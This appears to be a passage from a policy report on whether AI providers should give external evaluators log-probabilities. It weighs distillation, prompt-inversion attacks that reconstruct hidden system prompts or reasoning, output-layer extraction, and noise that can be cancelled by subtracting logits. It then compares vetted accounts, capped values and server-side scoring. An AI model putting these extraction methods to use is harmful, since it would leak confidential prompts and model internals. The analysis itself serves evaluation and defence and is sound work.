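Distillation trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs, and probabilities provide more information per query than text does. Suppose the teacher is the model in the earlier four-word example, which gives "that" a probability of 0.08. Text alone shows only which word the teacher produced, such as "the". Estimating the 0.08 with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 740 samples from the same context, whereas the log-probabilities give the exact figure from one query.

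The training arithmetic makes the difference plainer. Let p be the teacher's distribution and q the student's. If the student trains on the full distribution with the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the logit of token i is

gᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ

If it trains on a sampled token y instead, the gradient is

gᵢ = qᵢ − 1 when y is token i, and gᵢ = qᵢ otherwise

The teacher samples token i with probability pᵢ, so the second gradient equals the first on average. Text and probabilities therefore update the student in the same direction on average, but text adds noise with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This variance is 0.25 for a token with probability 0.5 and about 0.01 for one with probability 0.99.

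Much of an ordinary answer consists of tokens to which the teacher model assigns a probability close to 1. Log-probabilities add little to the text there, so they help the student model mostly at positions where the next token is uncertain. The sampling noise in text also averages out over a large dataset, so a competitor who can afford enough queries can distil a model from text alone. Withholding log-probabilities therefore makes distillation more expensive but can't prevent it.

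Distillation needs far more data than most evaluations do. Diff Mining uses 30,000 contexts by default, equal to the number of token positions in sixty 500-token answers. A competitor could do very little with sixty answers, no matter how detailed the probabilities were. A provider worried about distillation could therefore limit how many log-probabilities each customer receives and still give evaluators enough.

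### Hidden prompts and hidden reasoning

A model's next-token distribution depends on all the preceding text, including text the user can't see. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from this distribution. For Llama-2 7B, it recovered 27% of prompts exactly and many of the others in part.

They used the distribution at a single position, whereas Nazir and colleagues (2025), in the paper on compact next-token distributions mentioned earlier, used the distributions from successive steps of the answer. The low-rank structure that exposes a model's output layer also lets the attacker compress each distribution to the size of the hidden state without losing information. Exact recovery rose by a factor of 2 to 3.5 across their test sets, in one case from 17% to 60%. Their attack also improved with longer answers. A version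 trained on 16 steps recovered 5 to 27 percentage points more when it received 32.

These results are a good reason for a company not to give log-probabilities to users of a chatbot with a confidential system prompt. They are a weaker reason for a model provider to withhold log-probabilities from that company, because the company wrote the prompt. The provider risks a leak only if it adds hidden text of its own.

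OpenAI's interface gives developers a summary of a model's hidden reasoning and an encrypted copy that they can send back in later requests, but not the reasoning itself. The visible answer follows from the hidden reasoning, so the answer's log-probabilities carry some information about that reasoning. An attacker might use them to reconstruct part of it, and a competitor might then train a model on the result. Microsoft warns Azure customers that attempts to extract raw reasoning by other means may breach its rules.

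This may well be why OpenAI excludes reasoning models, but that is an inference. Reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and a few probability distributions from the answer are unlikely to be enough to reconstruct it word for word. The concern also doesn't apply to DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning anyone can read.

### Access for external evaluators

External evaluators have often had the same kind of access as the public. Casper and colleagues found in January 2024 that the publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary models had involved only black-box access and limited documentation, such as model cards. Developers ran most evaluations themselves and chose which methods and results to publish.

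The rules of the time did little to change this. The White House's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required some developers to share test results with the government, and drafts of the EU's AI Act provided for outside oversight of several high-risk uses. But Casper and colleagues note that calls for audits often don't specify the form of access. A developer could satisfy such a requirement by providing only text. Some companies have argued that this is enough. Google, lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input–output auditing.

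Log-probabilities fall between those positions because they are outputs but count as grey-box access. A rule guaranteeing evaluators access to "the model's outputs" could reasonably mean either the text or the full distribution behind it. To be useful for the methods in earlier sections, the rule would have to name log-probabilities and specify how many are returned per token and whether evaluators can score text they supply.

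Developers face no such limits, but an outside evaluator with access only to the public API could not repeat the logit amplification on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the forecasts of rare failures in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

An evaluator who relies on the public API may also have tests interrupted, because OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra's agent work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation for review. This safeguard is sensible for customers, but alignment evaluations try to provoke the behaviour that triggers it.

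Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had. For log-probabilities, an evaluator should therefore report the length of the top-k list, the reasoning effort, any rounding or noise, and whether the numbers came from the public endpoint or a special one. If a report says only that a model "showed no shift in refusal probabilities", readers can't tell whether the model was tested with its reasoning switched off.

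### Vetted accounts

The simplest compromise is to give log-probabilities to approved evaluators but not to the public. Providers already restrict access to dangerous capabilities in this way. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security specialists access to models trained for cyber work, with a separate approval for the most sensitive tier. OpenAI also offers a specialised biology model, GPT-6 Rosalind, to approved organisations on similar terms. Giving evaluators log-probabilities would need much the same system of applications, approvals and separate permissions.

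With full log-probabilities and access to the base model, a vetted evaluator could use every grey-box method described so far, but could also recover the output layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has a hidden dimension of 16,384, this attack needs slightly more than 16,384 full distributions. Diff Mining needs 30,000, and the divergence curve for harmful answers would need 16,500 if the evaluator measured fifty positions in each of 330 answers. Any limit low enough to prevent the attack would also block these methods, so the provider has to rely on a contract with the evaluator. The risk seems modest because the output layer is worth little by itself.

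Vetting evaluators has one drawback for monitoring, because it lets the provider identify their requests and route them to a different model. An anonymous account that receives log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens is therefore better for monitoring than a vetted account with full access.

### Capped and noisy values

A provider could instead give everyone less precise numbers, for example by setting a floor of one in a million and reporting every rarer token as being at the floor. Evaluators could still measure some rare outputs, because a long answer can be improbable even when each of its tokens is fairly likely. The twenty-token continuation described earlier has a probability of one in a million, although no single token in it comes near the floor. The floor does hide an answer's probability when one token accounts for most of the improbability, as the first word of a harmful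 answer often will.

Evaluators can also tolerate a fair amount of noise. If each token's log-probability has an independent error of 0.1 nats, the total for a twenty-token answer has an error of about 0.45 nats, or a factor of 1.6 in probability. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare failures had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so this noise would add little to it.

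If the provider draws new noise for every request, anyone can repeat a request 100 times and average the results, which reduces an error of 0.1 to 0.01. If the noise is always the same for a given prompt and token, averaging doesn't reduce the error. Logprob tracking would also work well with fixed noise, because the same error would appear before and after a change and cancel out.

The same cancellation is a weakness if the provider serves both a fine-tuned model and its base with identical noise. An evaluator could subtract one set of logits from the other and get an exact comparison. So could an attacker, and if fine-tuning left the output matrix W alone, what remains is

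logits_after − logits_before = W ( h_after − h_before )

This has the same low-rank structure as the original logits, so the attacker could find the hidden dimension as if there were no noise. Separate noise for each model would prevent this but would make small differences between the models harder to measure.

### Scoring on the provider's servers

The provider could also keep the distribution private and return only a value calculated from it. An evaluator would send a prompt and an answer, and receive the answer's total log-probability. Casper and colleagues describe a much broader version of this idea, "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any process on a model without being able to copy its parameters. Scoring an answer is one of the least demanding of these processes.

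Letting users score answers they supply reveals little about the model. An attacker could rebuild the next-token distribution by scoring one-token answers, but each request would reveal only one token's probability in one context. To find a hidden dimension of 16,384, the attacker would have to score more than 16,384 tokens on each of more than 16,384 prompts, which comes to more than 268 million scores. Jones and colleagues' main experiment used 1.9 million queries. A quota could therefore allow a very large evaluation and still make the attack impractical.

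Other methods would need their own services. For a divergence curve, the provider would run both models over the evaluator's text and return one number per position. For Diff Mining, it would return the 100 tokens that fine-tuning favoured most. It could also run the amplified sampler. These services would be easy for a developer to build, but the evaluator could use only the methods the provider had agreed to support.

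The evaluator must also trust the results, although they can check some of them by sampling. If the provider reports a probability of 0.3 for a short answer, about 300 of 1,000 samples at temperature 1 should contain it. The evaluator can't check a probability of one in a billion this way, yet the score is most useful for answers that unlikely.

The table shows which uses would remain possible under each arrangement if the provider also served the base model for methods that need one.

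| Use | Vetted account, full values | Top-20 list | Full values with noise | Scoring on the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of refusal | Yes | If both tokens are listed | Yes, for large shifts | Yes |
| Probability of a rare harmful answer | Yes | Rarely, and only with prefill | Yes | Yes |
| Divergence at each position | Yes | Only a rough estimate | Yes, slightly inflated | If the provider runs both models |
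| Amplification | Yes | No | Probably | If the provider runs the sampler |
| Diff Mining | Yes | No | For strong effects | If the provider returns the ranking |
| Perplexity differencing | Yes | Yes, with prefill | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting silent changes | Yes, if the model is the public one | Yes | Yes, best with fixed noise | Only if it uses the public model |
| Logit lens | No | No | No | Only as a separate service |

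A top-20 list is enough for monitoring and simple checks on refusals, and it is the only one of the four options that many providers already offer. Scoring on the provider's servers would also cover rare harmful answers, which matter more to a safety evaluation and almost never appear in a top-20 list.
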